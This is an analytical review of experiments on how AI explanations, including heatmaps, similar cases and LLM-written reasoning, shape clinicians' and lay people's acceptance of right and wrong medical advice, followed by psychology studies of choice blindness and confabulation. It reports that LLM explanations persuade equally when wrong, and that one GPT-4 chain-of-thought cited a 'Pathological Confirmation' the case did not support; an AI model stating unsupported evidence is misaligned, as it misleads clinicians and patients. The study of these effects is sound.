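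The explanations made the advice more persuasive, but the study could not show whether they made it easier to judge. The researchers used only patients for whom the AI's prediction was correct, so anyone who moved towards the advice also moved towards the right answer. The sample was also small, with 28 people after exclusions, including 20 nurses and five doctors.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations did not add to the AI's influence on specialists. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they chose an hourly dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases the doctors had no help, and in others they saw what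 other doctors had prescribed, what an AI suggested, or the AI's suggestion together with the features that most influenced it.

The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed unaided for the same patients. With feature scores, the shift was 85 ml an hour. For vasopressor, the shift was the same with and without feature scores. Doctors did not take significantly longer over cases with feature scores, averaging 83 seconds against 79 with the suggestion alone.

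Several differences between the two studies may explain their results. Panigutti and colleagues' system used medical knowledge to select the conditions it highlighted and gave its reasons in words, while some of Nagendran and colleagues' doctors complained that the features did not seem physiologically plausible. Intensive-care doctors also set these doses routinely, whereas nurses do not routinely predict heart attacks. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. No agreed correct dose exists for most patients with sepsis, so their experiment measured how much doctors moved but not whether they moved in the right direction.

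Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the feature scores did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the scores' usefulness at 2.22 on average and senior doctors at 1.97. A hospital that asks its staff whether explanations influence them may therefore get sincere answers that reveal little about the actual influence.

### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

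The same team then tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each physician examined the patient, read the chart and told the nurse what dose to give. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, and the physician confirmed or changed the dose. Four explanations appeared together beside the recommendation: examples from the training data, feature scores, predicted mortality and a comparison of the values the system assigned to different actions.

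Physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 eye fixations per scenario compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. An explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones. The researchers did not consider this gap appreciable, but they acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a real difference.

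Physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones. Intensive-care doctors have firm expectations about how much vasopressor a given patient needs, so an extreme dose may have looked wrong to them before they considered any explanation for it. Their final fluid doses, however, were about as close to the unsafe recommendations as to the safe ones. In another simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed a dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

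Gaze is limited evidence, because a doctor can stare at a list of factors without thinking about it or take in a familiar one at a glance. But a doctor has to look at an explanation to catch an error by reading it, and these measurements don't clearly show that doctors looked when they had most reason to.

### Boxes against similar cases

Prinster and colleagues directly compared highlighting with showing similar cases. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with an AI's help. "Local" explanations pointed to an area of the patient's own film, while "global" ones supported the AI's suggestion with similar images from earlier examinations. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes the tool as a simulation that drew a box around the suspected abnormality. The box was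 more precise when the simulated AI was more confident.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) reports that the kind of explanation affected both diagnostic performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of the effect. The researchers measured simple trust, their term for how quickly a physician sides with or against the advice. Both radiologists and other physicians placed more simple trust in the boxes than in the comparison images, whether or not the AI was right. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048 after adjustment).

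The boxes increased physicians' trust in both right and wrong advice, which suggests that they made agreement feel easier without helping as much with checking. If physicians had agreed quickly because the boxes let them verify the diagnosis at a glance, as the cost-of-checking account would predict, they should have been quicker to trust right advice than wrong advice. Comparing a film with earlier ones takes more work, and some of that work may be useful.

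Ud Din and colleagues report that example-based explanations had the most consistently positive results in their review, and they think this is because doctors have to compare cases actively. In one of these studies, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they were shown similar cases. Another gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, in what its designers called a "judicial" format. This improved accuracy and helped the clinicians match their trust to how reliable the advice was.

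These studies are small, and the evidence that the review ranks highest is less relevant than it appears. In that experiment, 118 people rated explanations of image classifications. They found computer-generated *counterfactuals*, which show how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer, more trustworthy and satisfying than heatmaps. But the participants were not medical experts, and an altered image of the patient is different from a similar case taken from another patient.

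Doctors' impatience with similar cases is another obstacle to their use. In the eye-tracking experiment, physicians looked at the examples from the training data more, relative to their size on the screen, than at any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict. Yet they rated these examples by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The examples may have been hard to use, or doctors may dislike explanations that take effort.

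### How studies come to favour explanations

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Clinicians understood the system better in 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding directly, trusted it more in 24 of 33, and made better decisions in 23 of 34. But Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon trial among those 23 because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. That rise is the difference between surgeons who had no AI and surgeons who had both the AI's prediction and its heatmap, and nearly all of it came from the prediction. A tally of this kind attributes the effect of the advice to the explanations, a confusion that Gaube and colleagues' first experiment also gives reason to avoid.

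Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations protected them, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found protection were the similar-case study and the "judicial" study, whose designers wanted to slow clinicians down. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

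The quality of this research is low. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Many studies only asked clinicians what they thought of an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues found reasons not to rely on such opinions, and a study of 27 ophthalmologists adds another, which is that they often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

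The kind of explanation seems to matter. Ten radiologists reading prostate MRI scans rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, mainly because they highlighted the wrong areas. Seven radiologists doing the same task with *concept-based explanations*, which relate the model's output to features doctors already use, reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that doctors need explanations they can compare with their own knowledge.

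### What a clinician can check

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output. A clinician can use it to catch a gross mistake, such as a pneumonia rating based on bone, but not to check the diagnosis itself. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, heatmaps did little to help clinicians catch such mistakes. Kayser and colleagues, who also tested heatmaps combined with text, found that a correct explanation misled clinicians into accepting wrong advice.

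The doctor also has to work out for herself why the highlighted area mattered, and *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to pick out whatever confirms a hypothesis they already hold. This makes it harder to say whose reason it is. A doctor who sees colour over the lower right lung and thinks "air-filled bronchi" can truthfully say she supplied the reason herself, but she may have looked for bronchi only because the system had already suggested pneumonia.

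Feature scores show which factors influenced the AI. A clinician can check whether a factor is true of the patient, for example whether the recorded fever was from today or last week. Panigutti and colleagues' display also listed conditions whose absence had influenced the AI, and a nurse might know that the patient has one of them. However, she can't easily check how much weight each factor should get. If a system attributes a high dose mostly to the patient's age, her training may tell her that age is relevant but not that it deserves twice as much weight as blood pressure.

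Clinicians seem to ask whether the factors make sense to them. In the interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own picture of the case, and four wanted plausible ones that could either reinforce or challenge it. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. An AI may be useful because it finds patterns that doctors don't know about, but doctors who judge its reasons by their plausibility will tend to reject those patterns. They will also be slow to question a wrong recommendation if its listed factors are the ones they would have chosen. Plausible factors are the easiest to adopt, since "low blood pressure, rising lactate" reads like something doctors could have written themselves. Nobody asked the doctors in that experiment for their reasons. The researchers say they had no detailed view of how the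 doctors reached their decisions, and suggest having doctors think aloud.

When an AI shows similar cases, the clinician can compare the earlier films with the current one, and those patients' outcomes don't depend on the model's interpretation. But the comparison is only as good as the AI's selection of cases, and in the bird experiment a mistaken AI usually selected convincing pictures of the wrong species. A doctor looking at a cloudy lower lung needs to see patients whose films looked similar but who turned out to have a condition other than the one the AI suggests.

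## Experiments with clinicians: explanations written in sentences

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation names the finding that supports the diagnosis. That may make the diagnosis easier to check against the film, but also easier to accept without looking. Experiments with medical students, radiologists and primary care physicians have produced conflicting results on whether written reasons mostly help people check advice or make them more likely to accept it.

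### When a fluent reason counts as evidence

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China, with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank used in Chinese medical exams, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question asked which of five drugs a patient should get, though the paper calls the students physicians and their answers diagnoses. The advice came from GPT-4o, a large language model, which answered 73.4% of the bank's questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a separate set of questions they answered alone.

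For each question, a student spread 100 points over the five drugs, saw the AI's recommendation, and spread the points again. Students earned more the closer their points were to the right answer, and more accurate answers also increased a donation to patients with a degenerative nerve disease. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of points on the right drug, so 60 points there scored 60%.

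About half of the students saw only the AI's recommendation, while the others also saw a paragraph of reasoning. One question concerned a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack five years earlier and needed a drug for his blood fats. The AI recommended atorvastatin. Its explanation compared his test results with the recommended targets, called atorvastatin a first-line drug for patients like him, and gave a reason for leaving the next-best option until later. A student could check the test results against the question, but to check the rest she needed to know the prescribing rules that the question was testing.

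Khanna and colleagues model the student as someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but who also treats a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. In terms of odds, their model is:

odds after advice = odds before × (AI's accuracy ÷ chance that a wrong AI names this drug) × persuasion weight

The AI is right 73% of the time, and the model spreads its errors evenly over the other four drugs, so the chance that a wrong AI names any particular one is 0.27 ÷ 4, or 0.0675. If a student gives atorvastatin a 30% chance, her odds are 0.43 to 1. Without an explanation, the persuasion weight is 1, so the advice multiplies her odds by 0.73 ÷ 0.0675, about 10.8, and raises her 30% to 82%. An explanation with a persuasion weight of 2 doubles the resulting odds, which raises her to 90%. In the paper, the weight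 is exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good explanations sway her.

The extra weight would be reasonable if right answers came with better reasons. Khanna and colleagues argue that people's right answers often do, because someone who is unsure hesitates and hedges. But a language model writes its explanation from the same information that produced the answer, and the explanation is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. On this view, explanations would push people towards wrong advice as well as right advice.

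| Accuracy after advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Advice right, student's first answer wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Advice wrong, student's first answer right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and took away 4.9 points when it was wrong. Both effects were largest when the student and the AI had initially disagreed. Among students whose first answer was right, those who then got wrong advice without an explanation kept only 35.7% of their points on the right drug. Adding an explanation took away another 14.4 points, so most of the harm came from the advice itself.

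These students had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Committing first was one of the forcing functions that reduced overreliance among crowdworkers in Buçinca and colleagues' study, but written reasons still led these students to abandon correct answers.

The researchers also used each student's points to calculate how accurate a perfect Bayesian would have to think the AI was to match them. With explanations, the figure was 88.2% when the advice was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. In the abstract, the researchers highlight that 88.2% is 15.2 percentage points above the AI's true accuracy. But when the advice was right, students without explanations already behaved as though the AI's accuracy was 83.9%, so explanations account for only about four of the 15 points. They added about three points when the advice was wrong. The similar increases support the assumption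 that explanations persuade equally well whether the advice is right or wrong.

Stating the AI's uncertainty did not remove the harm. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points on the right drug by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a good story makes an uncertain recommendation seem certain, but the difference between the two losses is only about as large as its standard error. Students who saw probabilities also had more points on the right drug to lose. Even with explanations, they kept 11.6% of their points on it, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation.

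### The net effect and the paper's sums

Overall accuracy rose, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the benefit and harm of explanations would cancel out at an accuracy of about 44%, where 6.3 × accuracy equals 4.9 × (1 − accuracy). Few hospitals would use a system that inaccurate. But the effects would probably change. Doctors who noticed frequent errors might stop reading the system's reasons, and a system used for hard cases will be wrong where doctors are least able to notice.

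The size of the effects is also less certain than the table suggests. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by the same researchers with the same number of students and decisions, reported that explanations raised scores by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 4.6 when it was wrong. Those effects give a net gain of about 1.9 points, although the draft reports 3.2, and a break-even accuracy of about 52%. The draft also reports the 14.4-point loss among students who were unsure at the start, while the later paper reports it among students whose first answer was right. Both versions found that explanations help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, and that finding deserves more confidence than any one of the numbers.

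The researchers then split the students at the median by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing advice. More accurate students who were unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points to explanations when the advice was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right. Less accurate students who were sure of themselves lost 3.7 points when the advice was wrong and gained 14.9 when it was right. The groups were small, the analysis was exploratory, and tests of whether skill changes the effect of explanations on wrong advice did not reach significance. Still, the pattern fits the rest of the data, since more accurate students have more right answers to be talked out of.

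Khanna and colleagues use these figures to argue against explaining everything to everyone, which they take the European Union's AI Act to require. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 for each error, and conclude that universal explanations would be worth $1.82 billion a year, while explanations given only to less skilled doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Even with the assumed costs, neither figure follows. A gain of 3.3 points on 500 million diagnoses would prevent 16.5 million errors, worth about $182 billion. The $2.59 billion comes from applying a gain measured in the less skilled half of the students to all 500 million diagnoses. If only that half got explanations, the average gain across everyone would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything.

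### Did the steps help radiologists catch errors?

Radiologists appear to have fared better with written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 patients each. For each patient, the radiologists saw a short description and a CT or MRI scan, then typed in a diagnosis. The cases came from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

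One group worked without AI, and three groups had advice from GPT-4. Of those three, the first saw a standard answer of about 60 words, the second a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, and the third a chain-of-thought explanation of about 190 words. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). That difference reflects both the advice and the explanation, whereas Khanna and colleagues compared explained advice with the same kind of advice unexplained. The closest comparison here is with radiologists who got the short answer. Those with chain-of-thought explanations were right 7.2 points more often (0.3 to 14.2), but this difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers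 adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081). Neither the short answer nor the ranked list significantly improved on working without AI.

Even this is not a clean test of reasons against no reasons, because the short answers often contained reasons too. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and further masses in her liver. The short answer linked these findings and proposed a cancer that had spread from the eye. The chain-of-thought explanation reached a similar diagnosis in six labelled steps. One step was labelled "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description gave no laboratory result and mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. A radiologist who copied that step into a report would have claimed a confirmation that the case description did not support.

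When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted 30.4% of the chain-of-thought advice and 30.6% of the short answers, so reading the steps did not help them reject errors any more than a short answer did. This result doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Acceptance was much higher for the ranked list, at 80.0%, but part of that may come from the format, since a list of five gives a radiologist five diagnoses to agree with.

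The accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the short answers and 65% for the first diagnosis on the ranked lists. As an invented example, suppose radiologists reach the right diagnosis 85% of the time when the advice is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Raising the accuracy of the advice from 75% to 80% would then add a little over two points to theirs, even if the explanation didn't help.

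About five of the 7.2 points remain, most likely because the steps persuaded more radiologists to accept right advice. That would be a benefit, and better than what happened with the students in Wuhan, who accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. But there is little evidence on wrong advice. The chain-of-thought advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, and only about 25 radiologists saw it. A different choice of four cases could easily have changed the 30.4%.

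### A sentence with and without a heatmap

Kayser and colleagues tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but did not specialise in them. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI systems so that participants' opinions of one would not carry over to the next. The AI was right 70% of the time.

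Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the explanations tested. This is a little surprising, since heatmaps alone did almost nothing to protect clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Each may make the other easier to check. If the sentence describes patchy shadowing at the base of the right lung but the heatmap highlights a different area, the clinician has a reason to doubt the sentence. The study did not test this mechanism, and some of the benefit may come from people slowing down when they have two explanations to look at. The researchers also asked after every case how useful the explanation had been, which probably made people study explanations more closely than they would on a ward.

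Three experienced radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and explained it poorly. Clinicians did better than when they saw the suggestion alone, because the explanation exposed the mistake. In another, the AI correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled food or fluid but again explained it poorly, and clinicians did worse.

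Clinicians therefore judge the explanation and use its quality as evidence about the advice, as Khanna and colleagues' model assumes. This works when bad advice comes with bad reasons, but fails when a system gives good reasons for a wrong diagnosis or bad reasons for a right one. A more fluent AI system produces fewer visibly bad explanations, so a clinician who relies on spotting them will catch fewer errors.

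Errors in an explanation don't always put doctors off, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed with the diagnoses more often when they were given a language model's explanations, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Skin diseases: the public, students and physicians

If professional knowledge protects people from persuasive but wrong reasons, lay people should be easier to mislead than doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

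In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They had help from an AI that was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the diagnosis the AI had proposed, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The table shows how much each form of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

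| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The ranking is the same in every column. Whatever made people follow right advice more also made them follow wrong advice more, and written explanations had the largest effect on both. Compared with the answer and confidence alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. These effects are close to those among the students in Wuhan, and by the same reasoning they would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 58%. Written explanations improved participants' overall accuracy only because the AI was right in 83% of the cases.

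The explanations applied a criterion too loosely more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves, a standard warning sign. A lay person looking at the mole would have seen that it was lopsided. People also found it hard to tell a good written explanation from a poor one. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, those who read written explanations were more accurate than those who saw poor heatmaps or poorly chosen similar images.

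In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Zewe, writing for MIT in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that incorrect AI assistance did not trip up the clinicians. The researchers describe medical expertise as a firewall.

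But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by the 15 to 21 points that lay people's did when the AI was wrong. The low starting point also weakens another measure in the study. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI completely would still misdiagnose two cases where the AI was wrong about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and so would usually count as deferential.

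The physicians also often didn't follow correct advice. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while copying the AI would have made it right about 79% of the time. The right diagnosis was among their top three about 60% of the time, so many did list the AI's answer second or third. Some of their apparent skill at rejecting the AI's errors may therefore be a general reluctance to put its answer first.

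Physicians' accuracy rose 17.7 points with written explanations, less than with any other form of help. It rose about eight points more for those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the interval around that difference runs from about 21 points in favour of the bare prediction to four points against it, so the difference could be due to chance. With written explanations, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. This may be worth more in practice than a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

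Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which separates the effect of experience from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher (0.4 to 13). This is better evidence that experience protects against deference than the comparison with the public, but the effect is modest and low accuracy inflates the measure of deference.

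### Seeing the advice before or after making a diagnosis

In both experiments, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's advice from the start. To keep the effort equal, everyone diagnosed each image twice, so the second group reconsidered their diagnoses with the advice hidden.

The order made no difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians, but it may have affected deference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

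The advice is sensible, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four physicians. Committing to an answer first also has limits as a remedy, since explanations misled the students in Wuhan even after they had done so.

The order in which a physician makes a diagnosis and reads the AI's explanation may affect whether she adopts the AI's reasons as her own more than it affects her accuracy. If she writes down "eczema" first, she has a reason of her own to compare with the explanation.

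### Expertise, task or measure

Xu told Columbia that experts evaluate an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence. The comparison between students and physicians fits this, and so do the radiologists, who rejected most of the wrong advice that came with chain-of-thought reasons. But more experience doesn't reliably mean a different response to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with the AI's diagnosis and an explanation than with the diagnosis alone. The researchers compared experience with gains for 61 of them and found no relationship. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations resembling clinicians' own significantly raised their trust and confidence,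 but not their accuracy.

Whether expertise protects a doctor from a wrong reason may depend on whether she can check it against something in front of her, as the cost-of-checking account would predict. A radiologist who reads that there are masses in the liver can look at the liver on the scan. A student who reads that statins take priority in very high-risk patients must either remember the guideline or believe the AI. This difference could explain much of the gap between the students in Wuhan and the radiologists, but that is a guess, because no experiment has given the same clinicians both kinds of reason.

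The researchers' choice of what to measure explains at least as much. An experiment can only detect harm from wrong advice if people would often have been right without it. The primary care physicians' accuracy without advice was too low for that, while the 22 general practitioners in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may have been too accurate to begin with. They diagnosed lung diseases with help from a conversational AI, choosing among three options, and saw its reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy was 97.5% with a reliable AI and 95.5% with an unreliable one, which left little room for improvement. The format did affect trust, which was highest for highlighted text.

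Measuring accuracy also fails to detect some of the people who adopt the machine's reasons. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm. The AI wrongly suggests eczema and explains why, and she changes her diagnosis to match. Both diagnoses are wrong, so the experiment records no effect from the bad advice, but she has given up her own diagnosis for the machine's, and probably her own reasons as well. Physicians who were wrong nearly nine times out of ten on their own could have made many such switches without any change in their accuracy.

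## Psychological experiments on defending choices and reasons that are not one's own

A physician who changes a diagnosis from ringworm to the AI's suggestion of eczema may have adopted the AI's reasons or simply deferred to it. Psychologists have come closer to telling the two apart in experiments that involve no AI. They secretly switch people's choices or mislead them about who wrote an argument, then ask them to defend the choice or judge the argument.

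### Reasons for preferring a rejected face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and on some trials asked for the reasons behind the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph, and slid across the card behind the chosen one instead. People then explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, while holding its photograph.

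Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Afterwards the researchers described the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped cards. Counting these, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked very different, but they noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*. When asked, 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would spot such a swap.

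Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some explanations could not have been about the original choice, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman swapped in looked solemn. A fluent, confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reason it gives led to the choice, and the same caution applies to a convincing justification in a patient's notes.

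### Altered political answers

Few people care much about the faces of strangers, but Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick on political opinions near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Volunteers marked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as a proposal to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original, which changed an average of 6.8 answers per person.

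Participants each explained about four of their altered answers and corrected 22% of those. When they corrected one, they said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected the researchers of changing the answers. The experimenter then added up the answers with them. The total put 92% of participants in the opposite camp, and they accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered total on a 100 mm scale, compared with 1.7 mm among 47 people whose answers the researchers had not altered.

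The paper's headline figure, that 48% of participants were open to switching sides, is generous because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after, and another 6% who started undecided and ended with a clear preference. About 29% moved from a clear preference to the other side or to indecision, which is still a large share in the last weeks of a campaign. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain were no better at catching the alterations.

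The effect on votes may not hold elsewhere, however. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. The researchers take this as a sign that people detect the deception without being aware of it. Some of the gap in confidence may instead arise because people are more likely to miss a change to an opinion they hold loosely.

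### What is wrong with a confabulated reason

In this literature, to *confabulate* is to give a sincere explanation that isn't based on knowledge of the actual cause. In a classic experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right but gave its colour or texture as the reason. They knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why.

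In choice blindness experiments, people seem to be wrong even about what they chose. On one reading, a participant who is handed the face she rejected and gives reasons for choosing it is defending a preference she doesn't have. Some philosophers defend another possible reading, in which she comes to prefer the face once it is handed to her, without noticing that she has changed her mind or knowing what changed it. The reasons she gives are then true of her present preference, and her mistake is to think that she preferred this face all along.

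Suppose a doctor first suspected heart failure, read the AI's explanation, and now argues sincerely for pneumonia because of air-filled bronchi. If she believes this and would reconsider on learning that there were no such bronchi, she holds the reason in the first sense of ownership. The reason could also be good. But if she remembers spotting the bronchi herself, she may be wrong about where the reason came from.

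If people really change their minds, the new opinions should last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people who answered political questions on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person. The software had moved two of these answers to the opposite side of the scale, and people accepted about half of the alterations. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted alterations had led to an opinion on the new side. A week later 41% still had, compared with about one in ten of the corrected or unaltered answers. So some people had changed their minds, but most accepted alterations did not produce a lasting change of side.

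Half of the participants only read out their supposed answers, and the other half also explained them. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had explained it moved about 10 mm further towards the altered answer on the 100 mm scale. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment with 232 people replicated the result. They conclude that arguing for a position one never took strengthens one's support for it.

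That conclusion needs some care because people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the alterations than those who did not (53% against 44%). This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the alterations they let through may have concerned opinions they held more loosely to begin with. Across all the altered answers in the first experiment, corrected or not, having to explain made no significant difference to how far opinions moved. If a hospital required doctors to justify AI-assisted diagnoses in their own words, more doctors might therefore catch a bad diagnosis as they wrote, while the rest might become more attached to it.

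### Doubts about the experimenter

Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swapped faces if asked to look for swaps. People's expectations seem to matter even without that instruction. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) repeated the face experiment on a computer with 77 students. After the eighth pair, a fake error message stopped the program for some of them. An actor playing a researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills to fix it.

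Of the students who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap the difference was no longer significant. The team found a similar, equally brief effect in two further experiments. In one, the actor sat in the waiting room, posed as another participant and criticized the laboratory. In the other, an online welcome message made the researchers sound inexperienced.

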